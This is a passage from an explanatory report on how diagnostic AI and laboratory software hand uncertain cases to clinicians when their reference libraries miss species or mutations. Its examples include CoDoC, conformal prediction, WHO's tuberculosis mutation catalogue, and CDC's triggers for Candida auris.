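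| Diagnosis | Data | F1 with no deferral | F1 on cases kept | Deferred, with uncertainty | Deferred, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.96 | 36% | 69% |
| Collapsed lung | Chest X-rays | 0.63 | 0.84 | 51% | 75% |
| Heart attack | Discharge notes | 0.74 | 0.88 | 38% | 55% |
| Any of a list of other illnesses | Claims records | 0.70 | 0.82 | 49% | 54% |

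The savings are large in three of the four tasks, but no clinician read any cases in the study, and the samples contained far more sick patients than a hospital would see.

The most useful finding for reference lag is that deferring only the cases on which models disagree can miss errors. Liu and colleagues also tried deferring every patient on whom the 50 networks disagreed. On the X-rays, this rule deferred nobody, because all 50 networks agreed on every patient's diagnosis, including the many they got wrong. Models trained on the same data share its gaps, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

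CoDoC, from Google and DeepMind, adds a deferral rule to an existing diagnostic product without changing it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, trained the rule on the product's confidence score, the clinicians' reading and the confirmed diagnosis for each past case. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the product or the clinicians did better, smoothing across nearby scores because confirmed cancers are scarce. It typically leaves cases with very low or very high scores to the product and sends those in the middle to clinicians.

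The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain two people read each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary. Using CoDoC to hand cases to that process would have reduced recalls for further tests from 48 to 41 women per 1,000 while finding as many cancers, and cut human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) puts the reduction in false positives at 25%. The original paper's figures imply a reduction closer to 20%, since the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 96.1% to 96.9%.

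CoDoC helped less with tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it with five commercial products that read chest X-rays, on data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. It reduced false alarms for three of the products but not for the two most accurate. To find out whether any rule based on the score could have helped those two, the team trained CoDoC on the test cases and let it choose up to ten separate score ranges in which to hand cases over. Even with that unfair advantage, it barely improved on the products alone. Both products were much more accurate than the radiologists, so there was little to gain from handing cases over.

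Another of their tests more closely resembles reference lag. They applied a breast cancer system to women from an American screening centre that it had not been trained on, and its accuracy dropped. They then retrained only the deferral rule, on 8,783 local cases. The combination of system and clinicians had a sensitivity 6.9 percentage points higher than that of the local readers (the plausible range was 0.4 to 13.2), with 55% fewer readings. So retraining a deferral rule can adjust for a system being less reliable in a new place. But these cases all had confirmed outcomes, and the system had already been trained to detect the disease. All the CoDoC results also come from historical data, not from use in a working clinic.

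CoDoC's more basic limitation is that it uses only the score. If a missing species gets the same scores as its listed relative, no rule based on the score can separate them. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, criticise CoDoC for handing over only when confidence is low, since some decisions are serious enough to need a person even when confidence is high. They would also take account of the patient's history and the system's known weaknesses. For example, one prostate cancer tool performed poorly on tumours altered by hormone therapy, so a hospital could send every case with that treatment on record to a pathologist, whatever the score.

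### Limited staff and changing conditions

Chow's rule counts every review as 4 units, but in a small laboratory the fiftieth review of the day may delay something more urgent. The simplest remedy is to cap the share of cases handed to clinicians, as Mozannar and colleagues do in their exact method. If 90 cases in 1,000 exceed the 10% threshold and staff can review only 50, the laboratory reviews the 50 with the highest error probabilities, which raises the effective threshold. With reference lag, a cap makes things worse because doubtful but familiar cases take up the limited reviews.

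More recent methods treat workload in greater detail:

- Nguyen, Do and Carneiro presented a method in 2025 that sets workload limits for each expert and for the system during training, so that the most accurate expert does not get everything. According to AlphaGalileo's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy*, it stayed accurate on colon tissue images even when 70% of three pathologists' annotations were missing from the training data.
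- Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, set both an upper and a lower limit on human workload. During training, a penalty on handovers grows whenever the rule exceeds the upper limit, and a penalty on keeping cases grows whenever it falls below the lower one. With simulated experts who tire, the method was more accurate than four earlier ones on four image collections, including colon tissue.
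- *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) puts each deferred case in a queue, so the cost of a handover depends on the backlog. The correct answer becomes available for learning only after an expert reaches the case.
- *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns who is good at what while the work is under way, within long-run limits on each person's load. It describes earlier work on workload as largely fixed in advance from stored data.

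Some of this research lets conditions change over time, but mostly not in ways that address reference lag. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with changes in which experts are available. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, follow changes in the clinician's accuracy over a shift or a week, and explicitly assume that the link between findings and diagnoses stays the same.

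*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does allow the task itself to change. Its system makes forecasts or, at a cost, uses an expert's instead. After each round, it updates its estimates of its own accuracy and that of every expert, including those it didn't consult. On three real datasets, it had a lower average cost than all eight methods it was compared with. However, in forecasting, the true value becomes known soon afterwards, whoever made the forecast. A laboratory seldom learns that a name it released was wrong, so a rule of this kind would get little feedback on the errors that matter most here.

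### How reference lag defeats the rule

Suppose that a laboratory runs 1,000 cases, 20 of which belong to a species missing from the library. The system gives all 20 the name of the closest listed relative, with a stated error probability of 5%. Another 30 cases really do belong to that relative, and none of them exceeds the 10% threshold either. The laboratory could respond in several ways:

| Rule | Known cases returned | Missing-species cases returned | Total reviews | Wrong names released for the missing species |
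|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return cases above 10% stated error | 90 | 0 | 90 | 20 |
| Return cases above 4% stated error | 280 | 20 | 300 | 0 |
| Return cases above 10%, and every result that names the relative | 120 | 20 | 140 | 0 |

The original threshold misses every case of the species absent from the reference data. Lowering the threshold to 4% catches them all but adds 210 reviews. Returning every result that names its relative to clinicians also catches them all and adds only 50 reviews.

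At the costs in the first example, handing over one of the 20 cases costs 10 units and avoids a certain loss of 100, so catching all of them saves 1,800. The lower threshold also returns 190 extra known cases, with stated errors between 4% and 10%. If these average 7%, each handover costs 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 7, which wastes 570 units across the 190 cases. The rule aimed at the relative's name wastes at most 300 units, by handing over the 30 genuine cases.

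Even the lower threshold helps here only because the stated error happened to be 5%. VITEK 2 gave *Listeria swaminathanii* a wrong name with 99% probability, which, taken at face value, is a 1% chance of error. Catching that mistake would require a threshold below 1%, which would return a large share of a laboratory's work to clinicians.

Chow's rule would have given the right answer if the laboratory had used the correct error rate. Of the 50 results that name the relative, 20 are wrong, so the error rate for that result is at least 40%, not 5%. Even 4 hidden cases alongside the 30 genuine ones would change the decision, because they would push the error rate above 10%.

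The example's 6% error rate for clinicians on the missing species is optimistic, because the two traditional bench tests for *Streptococcus pneumoniae* would have misled them about *S. nakanonensis*. If clinicians got half of the 20 cases wrong, each handover would save 46 units instead of 90. The rule would still be worth using, but improving the tests would then help more than improving the rule.

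Training the rule on past records doesn't remove the problem. If the "true" diagnoses in those records came from the same library, a species missing from the library is recorded as its relative, and the system's wrong diagnosis looks correct. Training then produces a rule that assigns these cases to the system, even though the system gets them wrong.

Outdated breakpoints can have the same effect. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for choosing antibiotics for urinary infections that can leave the choice to doctors where they usually do well. The method uses laboratory susceptibility results to learn which drugs would have worked. If a laboratory had interpreted those results using outdated breakpoints, the method would count some ineffective drugs as effective.

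A diagnosis that is rare in the reference data is much safer than one that is missing from it. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all cases to people, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class. Having few examples presumably made the model's predictions for that class uncertain, but a species with no examples may not have the same effect.

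The rule that returns results naming the relative works because someone outside the system knew that a species was missing from the reference data and which name the system would report instead. An audit can often supply that information. Real rules of this kind can be narrower than "return every result with this name", but they don't help with gaps that nobody has noticed.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases automatically

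*Novelty detection* tries to find such gaps by measuring how far a new case is from the examples used to train the system. For a bacterium, the distance might be the difference between its protein peaks and those of the most similar known example. A developer measures the same distance for known cases kept out of training and sets a cut-off that, say, 95% of them fall within. In use, the system returns any case beyond the cut-off to a person.

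Hendrickx and colleagues describe how the rule for dividing cases can run as a separate filter in front of the diagnostic model. A hospital can add this filter to an existing product without retraining the model, and can see why the filter returned a case to a clinician. But a separate filter cannot learn from the model's mistakes.

The method depends on unfamiliar cases lying far from familiar ones. This often holds for a mould compared with a library of bacteria, but it fails for sibling species. If the missing species in the 1,000-case example varies in the same way as its listed relative, a cut-off that 95% of known cases pass would return about 49 of the 980 known cases and only one of the 20 cases of the missing species. The rule that targeted the relative's name caught all 20 with the same number of reviews.

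A stricter cut-off wouldn't help much, because new strains of known species also differ from the stored examples. The models that Mortier and colleagues trained were less accurate on such strains. If a new strain can differ from the stored examples as much as a sibling species does, no cut-off will return the sibling species to clinicians and still accept the new strain.

Distance does not help when the meaning of a measurement has changed, as with the *Klebsiella* whose meropenem result depended on the breakpoint table. Alarms can also have causes unrelated to the reference data. Hendrickx and colleagues mention broken sensors, and a technician who picks the wrong instrument mode could presumably trigger an alarm too.

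*Conformal prediction* has a firmer mathematical basis. Instead of a single diagnosis, it gives a set of diagnoses that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. One common version works as follows:

1. Collect cases with confirmed diagnoses that the model did not train on, for example 99 of them.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so that bad predictions get high scores.
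3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, for n cases and an allowed miss rate α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, list every diagnosis whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.60, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.40. When the model gives two species probabilities of 0.48 and 0.47, the set contains both, and the case should go to a clinician as ambiguous. If no diagnosis reaches 0.40, the set is empty and the case should also go to a clinician. The system releases a result only when the set contains exactly one diagnosis.

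The 90% guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model tends to give longer lists. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case and the 99 earlier ones were equally likely to have arrived in any order. Reference lag violates this assumption because the new cases include organisms or variants that the earlier ones did not.

When the system gives the relative's name a probability of 0.95 for a case of the missing species, the set contains only that wrong name, and the system releases the result. The failure is also hard to see in overall figures. If the method still covers 90% of the 980 cases from known species, it covers 882 of all 1,000, or 88.2%. A laboratory checking a few hundred results could easily mistake the shortfall from 90% for chance, even though the method has failed on every case of the missing species.

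The system can also combine the same technique with distance. It ranks a new case's distance among those of known cases and returns the case if its distance falls in the most extreme 5%. Under exchangeability, this limits false alarms among known cases to about 5% on average, but it does not guarantee how many unknown cases the system will catch.

Recalibrating on recent cases helps when familiar diseases have changed in frequency or appearance. When the reference data lack a species or contain an outdated breakpoint, it helps only if the confirmed diagnoses come from a more current source than the system, such as sequencing checked against an up-to-date database. If a laboratory confirms diagnoses with the same old library, the 90% guarantee covers only agreement with that library.

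## Deciding what the system does when its reference has no entry

Novelty detection has to estimate how far a case lies from familiar ones. Systems that look up mutations in a catalogue have an easier task, because a mutation either has an entry or doesn't. When it doesn't, the software still has to report something, and its developers choose this *default result*. If the default is "susceptible", the doctor can't tell a mutation that experts have cleared from one that nobody has studied. If it is "unknown", someone has to find out whether the mutation causes resistance.

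The tuberculosis bacterium grows so slowly that testing drugs against a culture takes weeks, so many high-income countries now sequence its genome and look up the mutations in a catalogue. Two programs apply the same catalogue with different defaults, so comparing them shows the effect of the default.

### How a mutation gets its grade

The World Health Organization (WHO) published the first edition of its catalogue in 2021. *The 2021 WHO catalogue of Mycobacterium tuberculosis complex mutations* (Walker, Miotto and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built from 38,215 isolates, each with a genome sequence and a culture-based drug test. The second edition, WHO's *Catalogue of mutations in Mycobacterium tuberculosis complex* (2023), used 52,567 isolates. WHO's *Call for data for the third edition* (2024) asked for contributions by October 2024, but research published in July 2026 still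 used the second edition as its standard. Laboratories that use that edition compare new genomes with evidence from 2023 or earlier.

Resistant bacteria often carry several mutations, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible. The analysts therefore set aside mutations they already consider harmless and look for isolates in which only one mutation remains among the genes suspected for a drug. A mutation counts as "associated with resistance" if:

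- at least five isolates carry it alone
- enough of those isolates are resistant that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for their share is at least 25%
- resistance is significantly more common with the mutation than without it

The *rpoB* mutation His445Leu passed easily. It occurred alone in 210 isolates, and the lower end of the interval for rifampicin resistance was 85.8%. Leu430Pro, in the same gene, failed with a lower end of 17.1%, but WHO still put it in Group 1 under a special rule for mutations that cause borderline resistance.

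| Group | Grade | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Associated with resistance | Passes all three tests |
| 2 | Associated with resistance, interim | Weaker evidence, or a general rule such as "any mutation that disables this gene" |
| 3 | Uncertain significance | Evidence fits no other group, often because few isolates carry the mutation alone |
| 4 | Not associated with resistance, interim | Silent mutation, which leaves the protein unchanged |
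| 5 | Not associated with resistance | Evidence consistent with susceptibility |

"Uncertain significance" means that the evidence doesn't settle a mutation's effect, not that the mutation is probably harmless. The term covers two situations, as Westhead, Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Characterizing the performance of an antibiotic resistance prediction tool, gnomonicus*. Some mutations are rare, and more samples will settle their grade. Others, such as two common changes at position 306 of the gene *embB*, are well studied, but the isolates that carry them fall on both sides of the cut-off between susceptible and resistant, so more samples won't help, just as a bigger library doesn't separate species whose spectra overlap.

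Group 3, the uncertain group, is by far the largest for mutations that change a protein. For bedaquiline, one of the newer drugs, the second edition has 86 entries in Groups 1 and 2 and 947 in Group 3. That is still progress, since the first edition had only two resistance mutations for bedaquiline and three other newer drugs combined. Sequencing more bacteria adds uncertain entries much faster than it resolves them. Between the editions, 125 uncertain entries became markers of resistance and 43 moved to the groups not associated with resistance, while more than 21,000 newly observed entries joined Group 3.

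WHO also provides a flow chart for mutations with no entry in its catalogue. If the mutation disables certain genes, or meets another rule for the drug in question, it goes into Group 2. If it is silent, it goes into Group 4. Any other mutation defaults to "uncertain significance" rather than "susceptible".

### Two programs, two defaults

Westhead and colleagues developed gnomonicus, a free program that applies the second edition to a sample's genome. A sequencing machine produces many short fragments of DNA sequence, called reads, and other software lines them up against a standard genome to find the differences. Gnomonicus then applies three rules that matter here:

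- If a resistance gene contains a mutation that the catalogue doesn't list, the result for that drug is Unknown.
- If two or fewer reads cover a site where resistance mutations occur, the result is Fail.
- If three or more reads carry a listed resistance mutation, the result is Resistant, even when most reads at that site are normal.

TB-Profiler, the best-known program of this kind, classifies only the mutations in its own catalogue, which combines WHO's list with rules from the scientific literature. It has no Fail result, and it predicts that a sample is susceptible if a resistance gene contains an unlisted mutation and nothing else of note.

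Westhead and colleagues write that WHO's catalogue doesn't cover unlisted mutations, which seems to conflict with the flow chart. The confusion is understandable, because WHO spread its rules over a report, a spreadsheet and a data file, none of which contains all of them. WHO also released no software to apply the rules, so each developer has to translate the catalogue into code and can change a default in the process.

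The comparison of the programs used 2,663 public samples with both genomes and culture results, deliberately including many resistant ones. Each sample contributes one prediction per drug tested. The table covers the 13,821 predictions for which both programs returned a result and a culture test existed.

| Result | Gnomonicus | Resistant in culture | TB-Profiler | Resistant in culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
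| Resistant | 3,748 | 3,330 | 3,743 | 3,329 |
| Susceptible | 8,975 | 881 | 9,963 | 1,096 |
| Unknown | 1,071 | 249 | 115 | 43 |
| Fail | 27 | 8 | – | – |

Most of the difference comes from 965 predictions that gnomonicus reported as Unknown and TB-Profiler as Susceptible. Culture tests found resistance in 205 of them, or 21%. When gnomonicus reported Susceptible, it was wrong 9.8% of the time, so an unlisted mutation roughly doubled the risk of resistance. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, a handover is worthwhile above a 10% chance of error, so these cases should go to a person. Both percentages would be lower in an ordinary clinic, because fewer patients have resistant bacteria.

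Overall, gnomonicus reported about a fifth fewer resistant results as susceptible than TB-Profiler did. But it returned Unknown for 760 results that TB-Profiler had correctly called susceptible, about 8% of all the susceptible results in the comparison.

Fail was much rarer. Across all samples and drugs, gnomonicus returned it 194 times, in 66 samples. More than half of these were in *rrs*, a gene involved in resistance to streptomycin and related drugs. There were 20 in *rpoB* (rifampicin), 17 in *katG* (isoniazid), 9 in *embB* (ethambutol) and 8 in *pncA* (pyrazinamide). The remedy also differs, because after a Fail the laboratory should usually sequence the sample again.

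### What the accuracy figures leave out

None of this appears in the programs' sensitivity and specificity, which did not differ significantly for any drug. Sensitivity is the share of resistant samples that a test reports as resistant, and specificity is the share of susceptible samples that it reports as susceptible. Calculating either one requires a yes-or-no answer, so Westhead and colleagues counted Unknown as susceptible, as WHO had done. A hospital that compares only these figures will conclude that the two defaults are equally good.

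The Fail rule changed the figures by no more than the margin of error. Counting resistance mutations found in only a few reads had a larger effect. For bedaquiline, it raised sensitivity from 40.7% to 66.5% and lowered specificity from 98.6% to 97.8%.

The table below gives gnomonicus's accuracy for each drug. The second column estimates how often at least one program returned Unknown or Fail, by subtracting the number of samples for which both gave a definite answer from the number tested. Nearly all of the Unknown and Fail results came from gnomonicus.

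| Drug | Unknown or Fail | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delamanid | 24% | 12.9% | 99.0% |
| Ethionamide | 19% | 73.3% | 86.0% |
| Streptomycin | 11–12% | 84.3% | 99.4% |
| Linezolid | 8% | 29.2% | 99.8% |
| Moxifloxacin | 7% | 86.7% | 93.9% |
| Levofloxacin | 7% | 83.4% | 96.3% |
| Ethambutol | 6% | 87.3% | 83.7% |
| Amikacin | 6% | 75.2% | 99.0% |
| Kanamycin | 6% | 77.5% | 98.0% |
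| Bedaquiline | 5% | 66.5% | 97.8% |
| Clofazimine | 5% | 14.8% | 96.4% |
| Capreomycin | 5% | 76.4% | 98.2% |
| Isoniazid | 5% | 92.8% | 94.4% |
| Pyrazinamide | 2–3% | 85.8% | 97.0% |
| Rifampicin | 2% | 95.7% | 95.0% |

For rifampicin, Unknown is rare and the catalogue is good, but clofazimine is more worrying. Gnomonicus identified only about 43 of the 288 resistant samples, and at most 53 samples had an Unknown or Fail result, so at least 190 resistant samples were reported as Susceptible. The cause may be mutations in genes that nobody has connected with the drug, or mistakes in the culture tests, and a better default for unlisted mutations would not help in either case.

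Checking one program against the other would not help much either, because both use WHO's list. Both reported Susceptible for 853 results that were resistant in culture.

Software can also have defaults that nobody chose. In four samples, the reads at one site supported two different resistance mutations. Gnomonicus recorded a mixed result there and, because none of its catalogue rules applied, reported Susceptible. This affected seven predictions. Culture showed resistance in all seven cases, and TB-Profiler predicted all of them correctly. Developers could look for such defaults by testing a program on artificial samples that fit none of its rules.

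### One sample through both programs

Suppose a patient in London has started the four standard drugs for tuberculosis: rifampicin, isoniazid, pyrazinamide and ethambutol. The only notable finding from sequencing is one changed amino acid in the protein made by *pncA*, and the catalogue has no entry for this mutation. Such gaps are likely in *pncA* because many different mutations across the gene can cause resistance to pyrazinamide, and each is rare. The mutation isn't silent and doesn't disable the gene, so its significance is uncertain under WHO's flow chart.

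For *Evaluating the clinical impact of routine whole genome sequencing in tuberculosis treatment*, Park, Lalvani and colleagues (2022) followed patients at a London tuberculosis centre in 2018 and 2019. For cases with a failed or unknown result, the sequencing report typically arrived 35 days after the patient gave the sample.

TB-Profiler's report on day 35 lists the bacteria as susceptible to all four drugs. During the study, England's public health agency approved a procedure under which such samples got no culture-based drug test, so nobody orders one. If the mutation is harmless, the patient has avoided an unnecessary test. If it causes resistance, the patient is taking three effective drugs instead of four, and the doctor may learn of the resistance only if the treatment fails.

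With gnomonicus, the report lists pyrazinamide as Unknown, and the laboratory sets up a culture test. In the London study, the result typically came on day 75. Doctors usually reduce the number of drugs after two months, so the doctor may well have to decide before the result arrives. A susceptible result then does not change the treatment, but a resistant result shows that one of the four drugs had little or no effect in the first phase, and the doctor can extend the treatment or change the drugs.

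"Unknown" is the better default for this patient, but its benefit comes late. Another test can sometimes provide the missing result sooner. In the London study, 12 of 80 cases had no valid sequencing result for rifampicin, but in nine of those 12, a rapid PCR test that typically took about a day had already shown that the bacteria were susceptible.

### The case against returning every unknown

*No phenotypic resistance observed for most group-3 and -4 variants* (2026) tested whether such mutations cause drug resistance. The study used 1,475 sequenced isolates from patients in Central and West Africa who had never taken bedaquiline, clofazimine, delamanid or pretomanid. The team exposed cultures of 89 isolates with variants from WHO's Groups 3 and 4 to these drugs and found that most were not resistant.

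The exception was the gene *mmpR5*. The team found variants in this gene in eight isolates, which consistently had values above the cut-off for bedaquiline or clofazimine. Variants in three other genes related to these drugs were not consistently linked to such values. A laboratory could therefore set the default by gene, and order a culture test for an unlisted *mmpR5* mutation but not for one in *pepQ*. However, eighty-nine isolates are few for this purpose, and some of the variants were in Group 4, which WHO already considered probably harmless.

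The patients' bacteria had never been exposed to these drugs, so resistant strains had no particular advantage. The same mutation is much more suspicious in someone whose bedaquiline treatment is failing.

A default can also vary by drug. Westhead and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat unlisted mutations as susceptible for drugs where researchers have already found most of the mutations that cause resistance, since a new one is then unlikely to do so. They reject this default for bedaquiline and pyrazinamide. They also cite earlier work that used results for other drugs to infer that an unknown was probably susceptible.

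Reporting too many unknowns is harmful because each culture test takes weeks and uses up limited review capacity. If 2% of the unlisted mutations for a drug cause resistance, a laboratory has to run about 50 tests to find one resistant case. At the 21% in Westhead and colleagues' comparison, it needs about five.

Of the 80 London cases, 25 had a failed or unknown sequencing result for at least one standard drug. Park and colleagues attribute this partly to insufficient DNA and early problems with a new service, and they cite a failure rate of 9% elsewhere.

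A doctor who reads "Unknown" may also avoid a drug that would have worked. For tuberculosis that resists both rifampicin and isoniazid, WHO recommends a combination that includes bedaquiline. Leaving bedaquiline out for 40 days while a culture grows could do more harm than using it despite the uncertain mutation. It is probably safest for the system to order the test without telling the doctor to stop the drug, and to report how often similar mutations have turned out to cause resistance.

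### When the test doesn't read the relevant site

Gnomonicus can return Unknown because sequencing covers the whole gene. Most patients get rapid tests, which read much less of it. *Consequences of rpoB mutations missed by the GenoType MTBDRplus assay* (Mvelase, Cele and colleagues, 2023) describes two of these tests, Xpert MTB/RIF and GenoType MTBDRplus. Both look for rifampicin resistance in a stretch of *rpoB* only 81 DNA letters long, which encodes positions 426 to 452 of the protein. Researchers had believed that mutations outside this stretch accounted for less than 5% of rifampicin resistance.

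In a national survey in Eswatini in 2009 and 2010, 30% of the isolates resistant to both rifampicin and isoniazid carried I491F, a mutation outside the stretch of the gene that a rapid test reads. The test finds no mutation in that stretch, so it reports the isolate as susceptible to rifampicin and cannot flag I491F as unlisted.

Mvelase and colleagues studied the consequences across the border in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. In 2014, a laboratory there ran culture tests on every isolate that MTBDRplus had classified as resistant to isoniazid or rifampicin. MTBDRplus had classified 505 isolates as resistant to isoniazid but not rifampicin, and culture tests showed that 145 of them resisted rifampicin as well.

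The team sequenced 36 of these isolates, chosen at random, and found I491F in 16. Another 12 carried only L452P, which lies inside the stretch that MTBDRplus reads. The version then in use left out L452P because its developers had thought it clinically insignificant, but they added it in a 2014 update. Buying the new version would have let a laboratory detect L452P but not I491F.

The wrong results delayed treatment. Patients whose Xpert result had also been "susceptible" waited an average of 186.6 days to start treatment for resistant tuberculosis, compared with 32.7 days for those whose Xpert result was "resistant". The laboratory found these cases only because it ran both kinds of test side by side, and it later stopped doing so.

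Programs that apply the second edition of WHO's catalogue should report I491F as resistant, since it lists the mutation in Group 1. But a culture test ordered to check that result might contradict it. Of the 204 isolates in WHO's data that carried I491F and had rifampicin results, 88 tested susceptible in culture. A laboratory that always accepts the culture result would then reject a correct answer.

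A narrow test can't detect mutations at sites it doesn't read, but manufacturers can change the wording of the result. "No resistance mutation found in the region tested" is more accurate than "susceptible", and it gives a doctor in Eswatini a reason to ask for another test.

### A second database before a person

A system can fill some gaps without a person, because other reference data already contain the answer. The most detailed example is the hospital laboratory in Shenyang whose software sends failed identifications to a research library. The approved library for its mass spectrometer, VITEK MS, covers 1,316 species, and the research library covers 2,034.

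Nian and colleagues first compared the approved and research libraries on 2,397 isolates of species that both contain. The two libraries gave the same species for 91.7% of the isolates and at least the same genus for 95.7%. The approved library failed to identify 4.0% of the isolates, and the research library failed to identify 1.1%.

In routine use, automatic re-analysis raised the share of isolates with an identification from 95.5% to 98.7%. Automatic re-analysis of a small batch of bacteria took about 5 minutes, compared with 12 when a technician switched libraries by hand and almost 19 when the technician prepared fresh samples and repeated the original test.

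The 98.7% is the share of isolates that received a name, whether or not anyone confirmed that the name was right. The earlier phase gives a better idea of accuracy. Of the 128 isolates that the approved library had failed to identify, the research library gave a correct species or genus for 108 and a wrong name for two.

Both wrong names went to isolates of species missing from both libraries. Of the 21 such isolates, the research library correctly gave only the genus for 13 and no name for six. It mostly avoided confident errors on organisms it didn't contain, but the two mistakes replaced "no identification", which would have gone to a person, with a wrong answer. The laboratory's checks on weaker matches reduce this risk, but one of the two errors was classed as a strong match.

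The laboratory consults the research library only when the approved one returns no name. If a species is missing from the approved library but matches a close relative there with a good score, as happened with Biolog and *Staphylococcus devriesei*, the software never opens the research library.

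## Writing rules that return specific suspect results

Once someone knows which wrong name a gap in the reference data produces, a laboratory can send every result with that name to a person, whatever its score. Such a rule is a *case-level trigger*, which returns a case to a person when that case meets a set condition. The 1,000-case example used the simplest version, in which clinicians checked every result that named the missing species' relative. Real triggers must also work across several instruments and across software versions that differ between hospitals, and they must account for patients who may infect others while they wait.

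### The yeast that instruments named *Candida haemulonii*

The drug-resistant yeast *Candida auris*, first described in Japan in 2009, spreads between hospital patients and survives on bed rails and curtains. Many identification systems initially had no database entry for it and reported it as *Candida haemulonii*, a close relative that rarely causes invasive infections.

*Notes from the Field* (Escandón, Cáceres and colleagues, 2018) describes the size of the problem in Colombia. In 2016 the national health institute searched its database of invasive *Candida* infections for *C. auris* and found none. It then searched for *C. haemulonii* and found 75 isolates, mostly from intensive care. The institute obtained 45 of them, and all 45 were *C. auris*.

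The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) turned this kind of experience into a set of triggers. CDC's *Algorithm to identify Candida auris based on phenotypic laboratory method*, last revised in September 2019, gives the results that may conceal *C. auris* for each instrument and, where it matters, each database version. These are some of its entries:

| System | Version | Results that may conceal *C. auris* |
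|---|---|---|
| Bruker Biotyper (mass spectrometry) | Libraries that contain *C. auris* | None |
| VITEK MS (mass spectrometry) | Approved library 3.2 | None |
| VITEK MS | Older approved libraries | *C. haemulonii*, *C. lusitaniae*, no identification |
| VITEK 2 YST (biochemical tests) | 8.01 and older | *C. haemulonii*, *C. duobushaemulonii*, no *Candida* species |
| BD Phoenix | Not specified | *C. haemulonii*, *C. catenulata*, no *Candida* species |
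| API 20C | Not specified | *Rhodotorula glutinis* without its red colour, *C. sake*, no *Candida* species |
| MicroScan | Not specified | *C. famata*, *C. guilliermondii*, *C. lusitaniae*, *C. parapsilosis*, no *Candida* species |

Whether a result is suspect depends on the library version as well as the reported name. For example, "*C. haemulonii*" from VITEK MS needs further work if the laboratory has an older library, but not if it has version 3.2.

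For some entries, a simple observation reduces the number of isolates to send away. *Rhodotorula glutinis* is normally red, so a colony identified as this species is suspicious if it is not red. Three of the MicroScan names belong to yeasts that usually grow thread-like cells on cornmeal agar, which *C. auris* usually does not. If the threads are missing, the name is probably wrong. If they are present, the name is not confirmed, because some *C. auris* strains have also produced them, and CDC suggests considering further work even then.

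### One result, step by step

Suppose that a laboratory grows a yeast from the blood of a patient in intensive care, and its VITEK 2, running software version 7.01, reports "*C. haemulonii*". Under the algorithm:

1. The laboratory looks up VITEK 2 YST, older versions. *C. haemulonii* is on the list, so the isolate counts as possible *C. auris*.
2. The laboratory sends the isolate to a reference or public health laboratory. Suitable tests are mass spectrometry with a library that contains *C. auris*, or sequencing of certain stretches of ribosomal DNA.
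3. Without waiting for the answer, the hospital puts the patient under transmission-based precautions, which typically means gloves, gowns and a single room. It also notifies the state and local health departments and CDC.
4. If the second test confirms *C. auris*, the precautions continue. If the yeast really is *C. haemulonii*, the hospital can lift them.

Upgrading to version 8.01, the first VITEK 2 version able to identify *C. auris*, would not change these steps. According to CDC's current guidance page, *Identification of C. auris*, that version consistently recognises some branches of the species' family tree but not others, so laboratories should still forward every isolate of the *C. haemulonii* group. *External Quality Assessment Evaluating the Ability of Dutch Clinical Microbiological Laboratories* (Buil, van der Lee and colleagues, 2019) cites a test in which version 8.01 identified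 52% of 35 *C. auris* isolates. It identified all eight from the South American branch but none of the four from the East Asian branch.

How often is a suspect name really *C. auris*? In New York the answer was nearly always. Adams, Quinn and colleagues (2018), in *Candida auris in Healthcare Facilities, New York, USA, 2013–2017*, report on 99 yeasts that hospital laboratories sent to the state laboratory for checking:

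| Name from the hospital laboratory | Isolates sent | Confirmed as *C. auris* |
|---|---|---|
| *C. haemulonii* | 38 | 35 |
| No identification | 13 | 11 |
| *C. auris* | 6 | 5 |
| *C. famata* | 5 | 0 |
| Any other name or combination of names | 37 | 0 |

The Colombian data suggest that the VITEK 2 trigger also misses few *C. auris* isolates. Of the 71 that VITEK 2 had tested, it identified 69 as *C. haemulonii* and gave no species for the other two, so the CDC list would have caught all 71. Both sets of figures overstate how well the rule works, though, because laboratories mostly sent isolates they already had reason to suspect. They would not have sent a *C. auris* isolate misidentified as a species that raised no suspicion.

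Some isolates did get names that would not raise suspicion. In Colombia, MicroScan misidentified 13 isolates as species including *C. albicans* and *Rhodotorula rubra*, neither of which is on CDC's list for that system. *C. albicans* is so common that returning every such result would overwhelm a laboratory. *Clinical spectrum and factors impacting outcome of Candida auris* describes a 2014 outbreak in a Karachi hospital of a yeast that the hospital first identified as *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, or baker's yeast, which isn't on CDC's list either.

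*Investigation in clinical laboratories* (2025), the UK government's guidance on *C. auris*, avoids the problem by telling laboratories not to identify the yeast with biochemical methods. For a laboratory that can afford a mass spectrometer, this is probably better than a growing list of suspect names.

### How laboratories treated the suspect name

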